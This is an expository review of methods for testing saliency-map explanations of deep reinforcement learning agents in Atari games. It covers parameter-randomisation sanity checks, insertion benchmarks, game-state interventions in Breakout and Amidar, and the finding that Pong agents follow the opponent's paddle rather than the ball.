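Another test needs no planted cue. Replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so a map that looks the same before and after can't be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a procedure called parameter randomisation. They randomised an image classifier's layers one after another, from output to input, and measured how similar the map remained to the original at each stage. They also randomised single layers and left the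 others alone.

For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it passes the test because new weights always give a new explanation. Plain gradients also passed in deep classifiers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model, and edges often fall on the object that a viewer expects to matter.

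Some researchers have disputed how much the test can show. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also argued that a good map should partly survive partial scrambling. If a classifier's lower layers ignore the smooth surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. In their experiments, guided backpropagation predicted the effect of covering parts of an image better than plain gradients did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

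Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defended the method for game-playing agents. One of their agents scored well, but its guided backpropagation maps looked chaotic for the part of the network that estimates the value of a state. The maps led them to two programming errors in that part. A pure edge detector could not have produced this practical success. Most of their other evidence comes from judging by eye whether the highlighted objects make sense, a kind of judgement that Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be unreliable.

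Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, brought parameter randomisation to perturbation maps of agents. They trained deep Q-learning agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, and compared five methods on 1,000 states from each game:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers square patches with one colour and records how much the value of the chosen action falls.
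- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- RISE covers many random combinations of regions and averages the results.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, blacks out different combinations, and fits a simple model to the network's responses.
- SARFA tries to isolate the effects specific to the chosen action.

Scrambling the network's weights substantially changed most of the maps, but the blurring method's maps changed relatively little when the output layer was scrambled. This is a serious weakness because the output layer determines which action the agent chooses. Using black circles instead of blurs made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions, fixed most of the problem.

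The formula suggests why. Blurring a region disturbs the last hidden layer, and the output weights turn that disturbance into a change in every action's logit. The sum of the squared changes tends to be large whenever the disturbance is large, whatever the output weights are. So the original map partly measures how much a region disturbs the network in general, as in the example where all three logits rose together.

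### Uncovering the screen

A map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, so Huber and colleagues also tested whether the maps found the right ones. Their insertion test starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those the map ranks highest. At each step they record the network's output for the action it originally chose. If the ranking is good, the output should recover early, which gives a large area under the curve. They left out the reverse procedure, deletion, because it is too similar to how perturbation maps are made.

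They covered the screen in two ways, with black and with random pixel values. These are the average areas for Pac-Man when the output is the action-value:

| Map | Black cover | Random cover |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Blurring method | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

With black patches, Occlusion Sensitivity did far better than a random map under a black cover but worse than one under a random cover. Grey patches reversed the result. Blurring, which is meant to avoid depending on a colour, did about as well as the random map under both covers. Huber and colleagues had searched 4,918 parameter settings for ones that would do well under both covers, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain these results. No method did best in every game and every version of the test.

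Part of the reason is that a region's effect depends on what replaces it, and each method uses a different replacement. In most Atari games the background is close to black, so a black patch removes an object, while a grey patch puts a new one in its place. A network can react strongly to one patch and hardly at all to the other. Both maps may then be correct for the replacement they used, and whether "the ghost matters" depends on what would be there instead.

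The covered screens are also outside the agents' training distribution. Some agents gave a completely covered screen a higher value than the real one, so uncovering the important pixels could make the output fall even when the map was good.

The results also depend on which output is measured. Action-values combine how good the situation is with how good the action is. Huber and colleagues measured the second part separately by using the advantage, which is the action-value minus the value of the state. With suitable perturbations, SARFA did best on the advantage and Occlusion Sensitivity did best on the full action-value. For example, the score display gives a lot of information about how well the game is going but little about where to move next. The other methods regularly highlighted it, while the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined did not.

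Later benchmarks still involve these choices. *XRL-Bench* (2024) offers four fidelity measures for explanations of agents, and all four mask or perturb features that the explanation ranks as important or unimportant. In medical imaging, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that insertion and deletion results depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and which output the tester measures.

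### Agents trained by reward

The best recent evidence comes from changing the game's appearance and letting the agent keep playing, rather than from covering the screen. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. They added up the saliency on each type of object and averaged the totals over 50 screens. Bricks received about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action-values, and about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

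They then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the wall and the score display, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents. In normal play QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so nobody could have detected its weakness from those scores.

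This is stronger evidence than the hint pixels in two respects. The agents learned from reward, and nobody planted the cue. The recolouring also played no part in computing the maps. These came mainly from a method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, and gradient and perturbation maps showed the same heavy reliance on bricks. The new colour was outside the training distribution for all four groups, but only two of them failed, so novelty alone can't explain the result. The experiment tested only one large difference between groups of agents, averaged over many screens, so it gives less reason to trust the details of a single map.

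A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned points only from the first ball, while others also earned a reward each time they hit the second. When an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one with more saliency, even after the experimenters swapped the balls' colours. For agents that earned nothing from the second ball, the maps still showed some saliency on it, and those agents still sometimes played it. So the maps showed a real influence on behaviour that one would not expect from the rewards.

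To get a more complete answer key, Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 console so that gradients can pass through it. The rebuilt version's memory and screens match a reference emulator's exactly on 64 games. Because they know every step the console computes, they can check an attribution against the actual mechanism. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is exactly zero because the program stores the cannon's position as a whole number. A smoothed calculation recovered the link and put all of the gradient on the cannon. So far they have tested attributions only for the console, whose program is known, and not for a network that has learned to play on it.

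## Breakout and Amidar: changing the game to test what saliency maps suggest

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores whenever the ball destroys one. A good strategy is to dig a narrow tunnel through the wall, so that the ball can bounce between the bricks and the ceiling and destroy many bricks without the player having to return it. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post for the public, describes a deep Q-learning agent that learned to dig such a tunnel at one end of the wall, and calls the strategy surprisingly far-sighted.

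Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for this strategy inside a deep Q-learning agent. They recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and plotted states with similar activity close together. In one region of the plot, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once the agent entered that region, it stayed there until it finished the tunnel, and the future reward it predicted rose as fewer bricks remained in the way.

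Greydanus and colleagues produced a saliency map that seemed to show the strategy starting. The wall was mostly dark at first, but its far left lit up within 20 frames and stayed bright for the next 70. They called this a "tunneling mode". The bright patch was on the map for the network's forecast of reward, not its choice of action, so it was only indirect evidence about where the agent was aiming. Rosynski and colleagues later interpreted a Breakout map similarly, writing that their agent had started to understand where to shoot.

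An agent can open a tunnel without aiming to. If it habitually hits the ball to the same place, a gap will eventually appear there, and the forecast will rise as the gap nears completion. Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent aims for tunnels by moving the tunnel.

### Two more kinds of map

They used three kinds of saliency map: the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, Jacobian saliency and object saliency. Jacobian saliency is the plain gradient. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) brought it to game-playing agents, using a network with one part that estimates the value of the state and another that compares actions. In the racing game Enduro, the map for the value part highlighted the road, while the map for the action part highlighted cars only when they were immediately ahead.

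Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, introduced object saliency. Their program finds each object by comparing a small picture of it with every part of the screen. It then paints over the object in the background colour and calculates

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s is the real screen, s₀ is the screen without the object, and a is the chosen action. If the action-value is 10 with a ghost on the screen and 14 without it, the ghost scores −4, so its presence lowers the agent's forecast. The blurring method's squared scores lose this direction.

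### Editing the game instead of the picture

All three methods edit the image, which breaks the link from the game state to the pixels. Atrey and colleagues instead edit the game state, the game's record of object positions, remaining bricks and score. In Pearl's notation, a saliency method applies do(pixels), while they apply do(game state) and let the game render the result. They can then let play continue and observe the consequences. Moving the ball in the game state also changes where it appears in later frames, whereas a ball blurred in one frame is back in the next.

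Ordinary Atari emulators make such edits difficult because they do not label the parts of the game state. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, began rewriting Atari games so that an experimenter can pause play, change the state and resume. Atrey and colleagues used these versions, and they distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept under study | Example |
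|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player somewhere else |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that changes more than the experimenter meant to change. Most saliency methods distort the screen into one the game could not have drawn, although painting over an object can sometimes produce a screen that it could have. Whether an intervention counts as preserving or changing a concept depends on the concept under study. For example, mirroring a Breakout screen preserves "there is a tunnel" but changes "there is a tunnel on the left".

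### Forty-six claims

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed 90 papers to see how researchers were using saliency maps. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in all.

| Type of map | Claims | Offering an explanation | Tested by further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
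| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In all 46 claims, researchers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus. In 40 (87%), they also suggested what the agent had learned. They tested only three of the 46 claims (7%). Annasamy and Sycara tested two of these by altering the screen. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside its usual route, and the agent went by without eating it. They also turned a triangle of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

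The 7% figure depends on counting claims rather than papers. Yang and colleagues made 17 of the 46 claims in a single paper and tested none of them. Two of the 11 papers included a test, which is a higher rate but still low.

Some claims were also too vague to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show this to be false. One could count how often the agent fires at divers and at enemies, but the claim does not specify what result to expect. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the tunnel, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which results in it moving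 the paddle to hit the ball there.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues tested this claim on an agent trained with A2C, using a Breakout frame in which the gap in the bricks was bright on the saliency map. They mirrored only the bricks in one version and the bricks, ball and paddle together in another. They also slid the bricks sideways by different distances, sometimes leaving the ball and paddle in place and sometimes moving them to the far left.

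If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright patch should have followed the gap. Instead, the gap grew dimmer on the map when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not produce a mirrored map. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location. They show the result in pictures and give no statistics over many frames.

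The claim was about where the agent hits the ball, but this experiment measured only saliency. Foley and colleagues had already tested the behaviour, using two agents trained with PPO, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of complete. They gave the agent one life and up to four minutes of game time, repeated this 30 times, and recorded how long it took to knock out the last brick. The median ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. Whatever the board looked like, the less trained agent tended to send the ball to the right side, and the more trained agent tended to send it to the centre column.

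When Foley and colleagues launched the ball at angles that the agents had probably never seen in training, the agents usually kept playing, though their scores varied widely. Because the agents could cope with some changes to the game, the tunnel results are good evidence that they did not recognise and exploit an almost finished tunnel wherever it appeared.

The narrower claim that an agent can learn to dig one particular tunnel still holds. The agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied dug on the left, and Foley and colleagues say that their agents were good at making only one specific tunnel. Atrey and colleagues say only that the aiming hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, drop that qualification and say that the mirrored bricks refute the hypothesis that agents learn to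 aim at tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned policy should treat equivalent scenes alike. A person would, but the agent's training doesn't require it. An agent that always digs on the left rarely sees a half-finished tunnel on the right, so its network can learn to respond differently to the two sides. Editing the game state produces only screens that the game can draw, but a mirrored screen may still be outside the agent's training distribution. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that they could have made all their Breakout changes by editing pixels, so the advantage over blurring in this experiment came from using plausible screens, not from editing the game state.

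The mirrored map also doesn't show that the original map was wrong. If blurring the gap on the original screen changed the network's output, the gap had an input effect on that screen, regardless of what happens on another. A deep Q-learning agent might also give different results in these tests. The tunnel story began with deep Q-learning agents, but these tests used A2C and PPO agents, and Beylier and colleagues found that saliency patterns differ between learning algorithms.

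### The score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. They suggested that the agent might use the score to look up its next move. This could work because Amidar is deterministic. An agent that takes the same route in every game will see the same score at the same point, so the score indicates how far along the route it is.

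They changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 games for each, measuring the first 1,000 steps. The agent collected less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, and how much less depended on the change. The saliency of the score stayed close to its course in the unedited game. They then calculated how far the changes in reward and in saliency went together, for each type of map:

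| Change to the displayed score | Object | Blurring | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Set to a random number up to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000, then lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations for object saliency were insignificant for all but one change, but in their results three of the four were significant, and only the one for the fixed score was not (p = 0.20). The significant correlations still give the maps little support. With 1,000 steps, even a weak correlation is significant, and a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only 7.5% of the variance. Successive steps of a game are also not independent, so the p-values are too low. Part of the correlation may also come from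 the analysis, because Atrey and colleagues held an agent's reward constant and set the saliency to zero after the agent died.

The paper correctly concludes that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied different results. But the experiment also supports the maps, because they highlighted the score and changing the score changed how well the agent played. Unlike the hint pixels, the score was not a planted cue, and most people would not have expected it to matter.

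There was also no strong reason for the saliency to change. Suppose an agent goes left when the score is 40 and right when it is 50, and that in both cases painting over the score lowers the chosen action's value from 5 to 3. The object saliency is 2 each time, though the actions are opposite. The map measures how much hiding the score changes the chosen action's value. One has to vary the score and observe the actions to find out how the agent uses it.

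The four changes don't establish that the agent used the score to look up its moves. A score of 3,000 at the start of a game is unfamiliar and could disrupt even an agent that makes little use of the score in normal play. A more precise test would show the agent a score from later in its usual route and check whether it made the turn that normally goes with that score, since total reward is too crude a measure to detect this.

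Zahavy and colleagues had suspected a similar dependence in Breakout. After clearing the first wall, the player faces an identical one, with only the score different. The best agents at the time scored about 450 points out of a possible 896, little more than the 448 points for the first wall. Jacobian maps highlighted the score, so Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that could not see it. Resetting the displayed score at the start of the second wall would be an easier test, since it needs no retraining.

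Lu and colleagues give the displayed score as an example of a non-causal factor in Atari games, and they train their own agents to ignore such factors. They are right about the environment, because changing the number on the screen earns no points. But the Amidar agent's behaviour depended on that number, probably because it was a proxy for progress through the maze. An explanation that left out the score as non-causal would miss an important influence on that agent's behaviour.

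### Enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues thought Amidar's enemies looked brighter in the maps when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. They recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames of one game, then moved the enemies nearer or farther and computed new maps. The table gives the correlations between distance and saliency, with an asterisk where p < 0.05. A negative number means closer enemies were brighter.

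| Enemy | Object, observed | Object, moved | Blurring, observed | Blurring, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

The object figure for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit its reported p-value of 0.35.

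Atrey and colleagues found significant correlations in the observed game, although they say there was no correlation. With object saliency, two of the five correlations were significant, in opposite directions. With the blurring method, all five were significant and closer enemies were brighter, as the researchers had thought from watching. When they moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still showed a significant effect, with the blurring method (p = 0.01), and one such result among ten could easily be chance.

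As with the barometer and the storm, a third factor, perhaps the player's place in the maze, may have made enemies both near and bright on the saliency map. The corrected reading makes a better case for intervention than the original. Atrey and colleagues concluded that observation alone can sometimes expose a false hypothesis, but with the blurring maps, observation would have supported the hypothesis and only the intervention counted against it.

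The evidence from moving the enemies is limited, though. For several enemies, the reported correlations and p-values imply only a little over 100 measurements, so the test could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.2. The Jacobian results, including the p-values, are zero for every enemy. A flat relationship should have a p-value near 1, so these zeros probably come from a failed calculation.

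Even if distance has no effect on saliency, the maps may be faithful. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) tested whether Amidar agents avoid enemies. The enemies normally follow fixed loops, so the researchers replaced the loops with other rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. One A2C agent did surprisingly well in this test, but only because it used a button that lets the player jump past enemies. Without the button, it died quickly under every rule except the one it had trained on. Tosch and colleagues concluded that the agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

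An agent like that has little use for an enemy's current distance, so a faithful map would not brighten as the enemy approached. In that case, the viewer was wrong to assume that the agent avoided enemies as a person would. The other two experiments also cast doubt on inferring a strategy from a bright region, but none of the three shows that a bright region had no effect on the network's output.

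### Later responses

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps for exploration rather than explanation, and some later researchers agree. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) cites Atrey and colleagues' results and treats saliency as helpful but not enough by itself.

Beylier and colleagues cite the 7% figure as a reason for their more systematic method. They track each object's total saliency on the same screens throughout training, so any change in the totals must come from the network's weights rather than the objects' colour or shape. They also check whether differences in saliency go with differences in behaviour, as in their test with recoloured bricks. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is much better evidence for a saliency map than a plausible interpretation of its highlighted regions.

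*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) uses an approach between blurring pixels and editing the game. A generative network generates a complete, realistic Atari screen on which the agent would choose a different action, and highlights what changed. This avoids grey patches and doesn't require rewriting the game. But because the screen doesn't come from the game, it may not correspond to any game state, and if several objects change at once, the picture does not show which of them changed the action.

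## Pong: the agent that follows its opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down one side of the screen and bat a ball back and forth. A player scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. In the Atari version, a learning agent plays against a fixed computer opponent. Researchers usually report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21.

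Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat this opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top, but their saliency maps suggested otherwise. As the ball approached, the map was bright over the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the winning shot, it was bright over the ball. The researchers concluded that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent had learned a precise series of actions and hardly needed to track either.

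The network's memory of earlier frames could also explain the map. The method blurs only the newest frame, so that memory may have made up for the blur over the ball.

Later maps looked different. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show maps for Pong agents trained with PPO and DQN that are bright over the ball and both paddles. This seems sensible, since a player needs to know where the ball and both paddles are to hit the ball past its opponent. The two sets of maps are compatible because they come from different agents. Greydanus and colleagues used A3C for training and a network with memory, whereas the later agents saw the last four frames together.

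A bright patch over the opponent's paddle is consistent with at least two strategies. The agent may be aiming away from the opponent, or it may be using the opponent's position to decide where to move its own paddle. These strategies couldn't be told apart from the maps, and Delfosse and colleagues found the second one only when they built an interpretable agent.

### An agent built from named concepts

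A concept bottleneck model first turns its input into a set of named concepts, then computes its output from those concepts alone. Researchers had used such models mainly to classify images, with concepts such as an object's colour. Delfosse and colleagues adapted the idea to agents, which also need to know how objects stand in relation to one another. Their agent works in stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with each one's type, size, colour, present position and previous position.
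2. A set of fixed functions, chosen in advance by people, turns the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector picks a move from these numbers.

If ω is the extractor, μ the set of functions and ρ the selector, the policy is

π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s)))

The selector is first a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, which learns from reward over 20 million frames. An algorithm called VIPER then copies it into a decision tree, which replaces the network during play. The tree's branches are therefore a built-in explanation of the agent's moves.

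The second stage matters because each branch of a tree compares one number with a threshold. A network can subtract one height from another, but a tree can only approximate the result with many branches. When Delfosse and colleagues left out the relations, the tree agents did worse in six of nine Atari games, while agents that kept the network did clearly worse in only one.

The tree explains only the last stage. In these experiments, a program called OCAtari read the objects from the console's memory, so the agent never had to interpret a picture. With a trained object detector, the first stage would be a network that nobody can read, making the agent the kind of partly readable model that Madsen and colleagues warn about. Delfosse and colleagues simulated the mistakes such a detector would make by hiding 5% of the objects and randomly shifting positions by a few pixels. The network versions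 still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

The tree agent was readable and still played Pong about as well as an ordinary deep agent that learned from the screen with the same algorithm. Their average scores were 17.2 and 16.4, respectively.

### The distance between the paddles

In Skiing, the tree agent turned right because the flag on its left was more than 15 pixels away, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's branches for one state and found that the agent's choice of action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed to largely ignore the ball.

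The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, even while the ball is travelling away. The researchers let a randomly moving agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6%, and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 99.5%.

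Suppose the agent's paddle is 30 pixels below the ball and 28 pixels below the opponent's paddle. The agent will move up whether its rule is to match the ball's height or the opponent's. As long as the opponent keeps following the ball, the two rules almost always produce the same move, so the agent earns little extra reward by following the ball itself. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent might favour the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the Atari screen, which makes the paddle a steadier guide.

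Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown, but others had come close to it. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained on a home-made version of Pong against two kinds of opponent. One always tracked the ball, like the Atari opponent, and the other moved at random when the ball was moving away from it. Agents seemed to learn a better policy against the constant tracker, often winning with 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. The paper suggested that these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, and judged them unsuitable for playing against people. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) also noted that the Atari opponent follows the ball, and measured a lower correlation of 0.84 over ten random games. Delfosse and colleagues added an agent whose rule anyone could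 read, and tested whether ordinary deep agents shared its weakness.

### Hiding and freezing the opponent

In one test, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The agent could still see the ball, which moved as before. Deep agents and tree agents that had learned on normal Pong both fell to about the level of random play. Other agents trained with DQN failed similarly.

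For another, they left the opponent visible but stopped it from moving after it returned the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *HackAtari*. The game's source code isn't public, so they change numbers in the console's memory while the game runs. Two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so only a change to the other has any effect. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, their program resets that cell to the height at which the opponent hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

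PPO agents trained on normal Pong scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against this "lazy" opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it, so the modified game is winnable. The *HackAtari* paper compares the result to CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

The agents' scores fell less with the lazy opponent than with the invisible one. A score of −12.6 means that the agent won about eight points for every 21 it lost, while a random player wins about one. Some of those points may come from shots that stay near the height at which the opponent hit them, which an agent lined up with the frozen paddle would return by luck. The agents may also make some use of the ball, and an average score isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

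To try to fix the problem, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with some concepts they considered unimportant, such as colour, and trained an agent on what remained. It scored 17.5 in normal Pong, about the same as before, and it could also play against the invisible opponent. The second result is almost guaranteed by the first, because the two versions of the game are identical to an agent that never receives the opponent's position. But the agent's score does show that it is possible to win at Pong without seeing the opponent. A ball that hits the last few pixels at either end of the paddle flies off steeply, which makes it hard for the opponent to catch.

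### A real cause of action and a proxy for the ball

The opponent's paddle is a cause of the tree agent's moves, in the sense of an input effect, so an attribution that gave it a high score would be correct.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position indicates where the ball is. Moving the paddle, however, doesn't move the ball. The paddle is a proxy, like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example. An agent can use it to meet the ball only while the opponent keeps tracking the ball.

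The opponent can still affect the agent's success by blocking its shots. A skilled player would look at the opponent when choosing where to hit the ball and ignore it when moving to meet the ball. This made the saliency maps easy to misread. People who saw the opponent's paddle highlighted could assume the agent was aiming past it.

The results don't quite justify Delfosse and colleagues' doubts about the faithfulness of such maps. The maps marked the opponent's paddle as important, and hiding the paddle ruined the agents' play, so the maps were right about the paddle. They may also have been right about the ball, since a network could need both objects to choose well. Delfosse and colleagues' complaint that the maps lack detail is stronger. A score for each region doesn't show whether the agent compares the opponent's height with its own or looks for a gap to shoot through. Conditional Shapley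 values would do no better, since they would split the credit between the ball and the opponent as they did between the arrow and the distance.

The internal mechanism is known for the tree but not for the deep agents. The tree subtracts one paddle's height from the other's and compares the result with a threshold. The deep agents' collapse shows that they depended on seeing the opponent, but not how they used what they saw. They might use the same rule as the tree, or combine the opponent's height with the flickering ball to better estimate the ball's position. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that a deep agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. That is a plausible guess, but nobody had traced the calculation inside the network.

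The tree agent was readable but still learned the proxy, because it had learned from the same rewards in the same game, where following the opponent works. Its builders found a specific and surprising rule in the tree, so they knew what to look for in the opponent's behaviour and which change to the game would test it. Someone still had to read the right branch and find it odd. The named concepts also made the repair easy, since removing the opponent only meant deleting it from a list of objects.

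### Unfamiliar screens

A network might fail the test with the invisible opponent because the input is unfamiliar, even if it had not been using the opponent to find the ball. The agents had seen two paddles in every frame of their training, so a screen with one paddle is off-distribution. The tree agent's failure is even less informative, because a rule based on the distance between two paddles has no meaningful input when one paddle is missing.

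The lazy opponent is a better test. Both paddles are visible, their colours and shapes are normal, and each is somewhere it could be in an ordinary game. Only the combination of positions is unusual, because the ball and the opponent are at different heights. No test of a proxy can avoid this kind of problem, which also arose with the road signs. To find out whether an agent follows the ball or the opponent, an experimenter has to separate them, and in normal play they are almost never apart.

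The unusual combination matters little for the tree agent, because its rule gives a definite answer for any pair of paddle heights. If the opponent stays at 80 while the ball drops to 150, a tree that compares paddle heights will move its paddle towards 80. For a deep agent, the fall in score could mean that it follows the same rule, but it could also mean that the network becomes erratic when the ball and the opponent separate.

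### People as controls

Blüml and colleagues tried to rule out another explanation, that the modified games are harder. They used an enlarged HackAtari, which by then had more than 224 variations of 33 games, and chose variations that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They tested agents on 17 games and 32 variations. One sentence in the paper gives the number of variations as 30, but the full list contains 32.

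The researchers also asked people to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers analysed 128, excluding those who had stopped playing properly or had reported technical trouble. The paper also gives the number of players as 134 but doesn't explain that figure.

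The researchers measured the change in performance relative to random play:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is a player's score in the original game and R is a random player's, while M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. A player who falls to random level has a change of −100%. These are the results for Pong with the lazy opponent, with the changes worked out from the published scores:

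| Player | Original | Lazy opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |
| Random | −20.6 | −20.6 | – |

An agent trained with IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once, was worse at normal Pong but barely affected by the lazy opponent. So an agent that learns from pixels does not have to rely on its opponent. Two PPO agents that received masks marking the objects, instead of the raw screen, also did far better against the lazy opponent than the ordinary PPO agent. Each scored 12, down from 18 and 19 in the original game.

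The percentage makes the human result for Pong look stronger than it is. People lost heavily in both versions, and the 95% intervals for their scores overlap widely (−18 to −10 in the original and −17 to −6 in the variation). Against the lazy opponent, they scored only about three points better than the DQN agent. These figures give no sign that the lazy opponent makes Pong harder, but they don't show that people play it well.

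The contrast is clearer in some other games. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, people improved from about 18 crossings to 36, while the DQN agent fell from 27 to none. In Boxing, turning the agent's own boxer red cut DQN's score from 92 points to −2. Across the 15 games, people improved in 13, did slightly worse in Bank Heist, and did clearly worse in Ms. Pacman, where the maze had changed. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other deep agents generally lost more.

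The tree agents' performance fell the least, by 20% overall and by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Part of this advantage comes from their inputs, which are lists of positions, so a change in a boxer's colour doesn't affect them. When the variation changed how a game works, the tree agents often failed too, as expected of agents that can learn the same proxies as the others.

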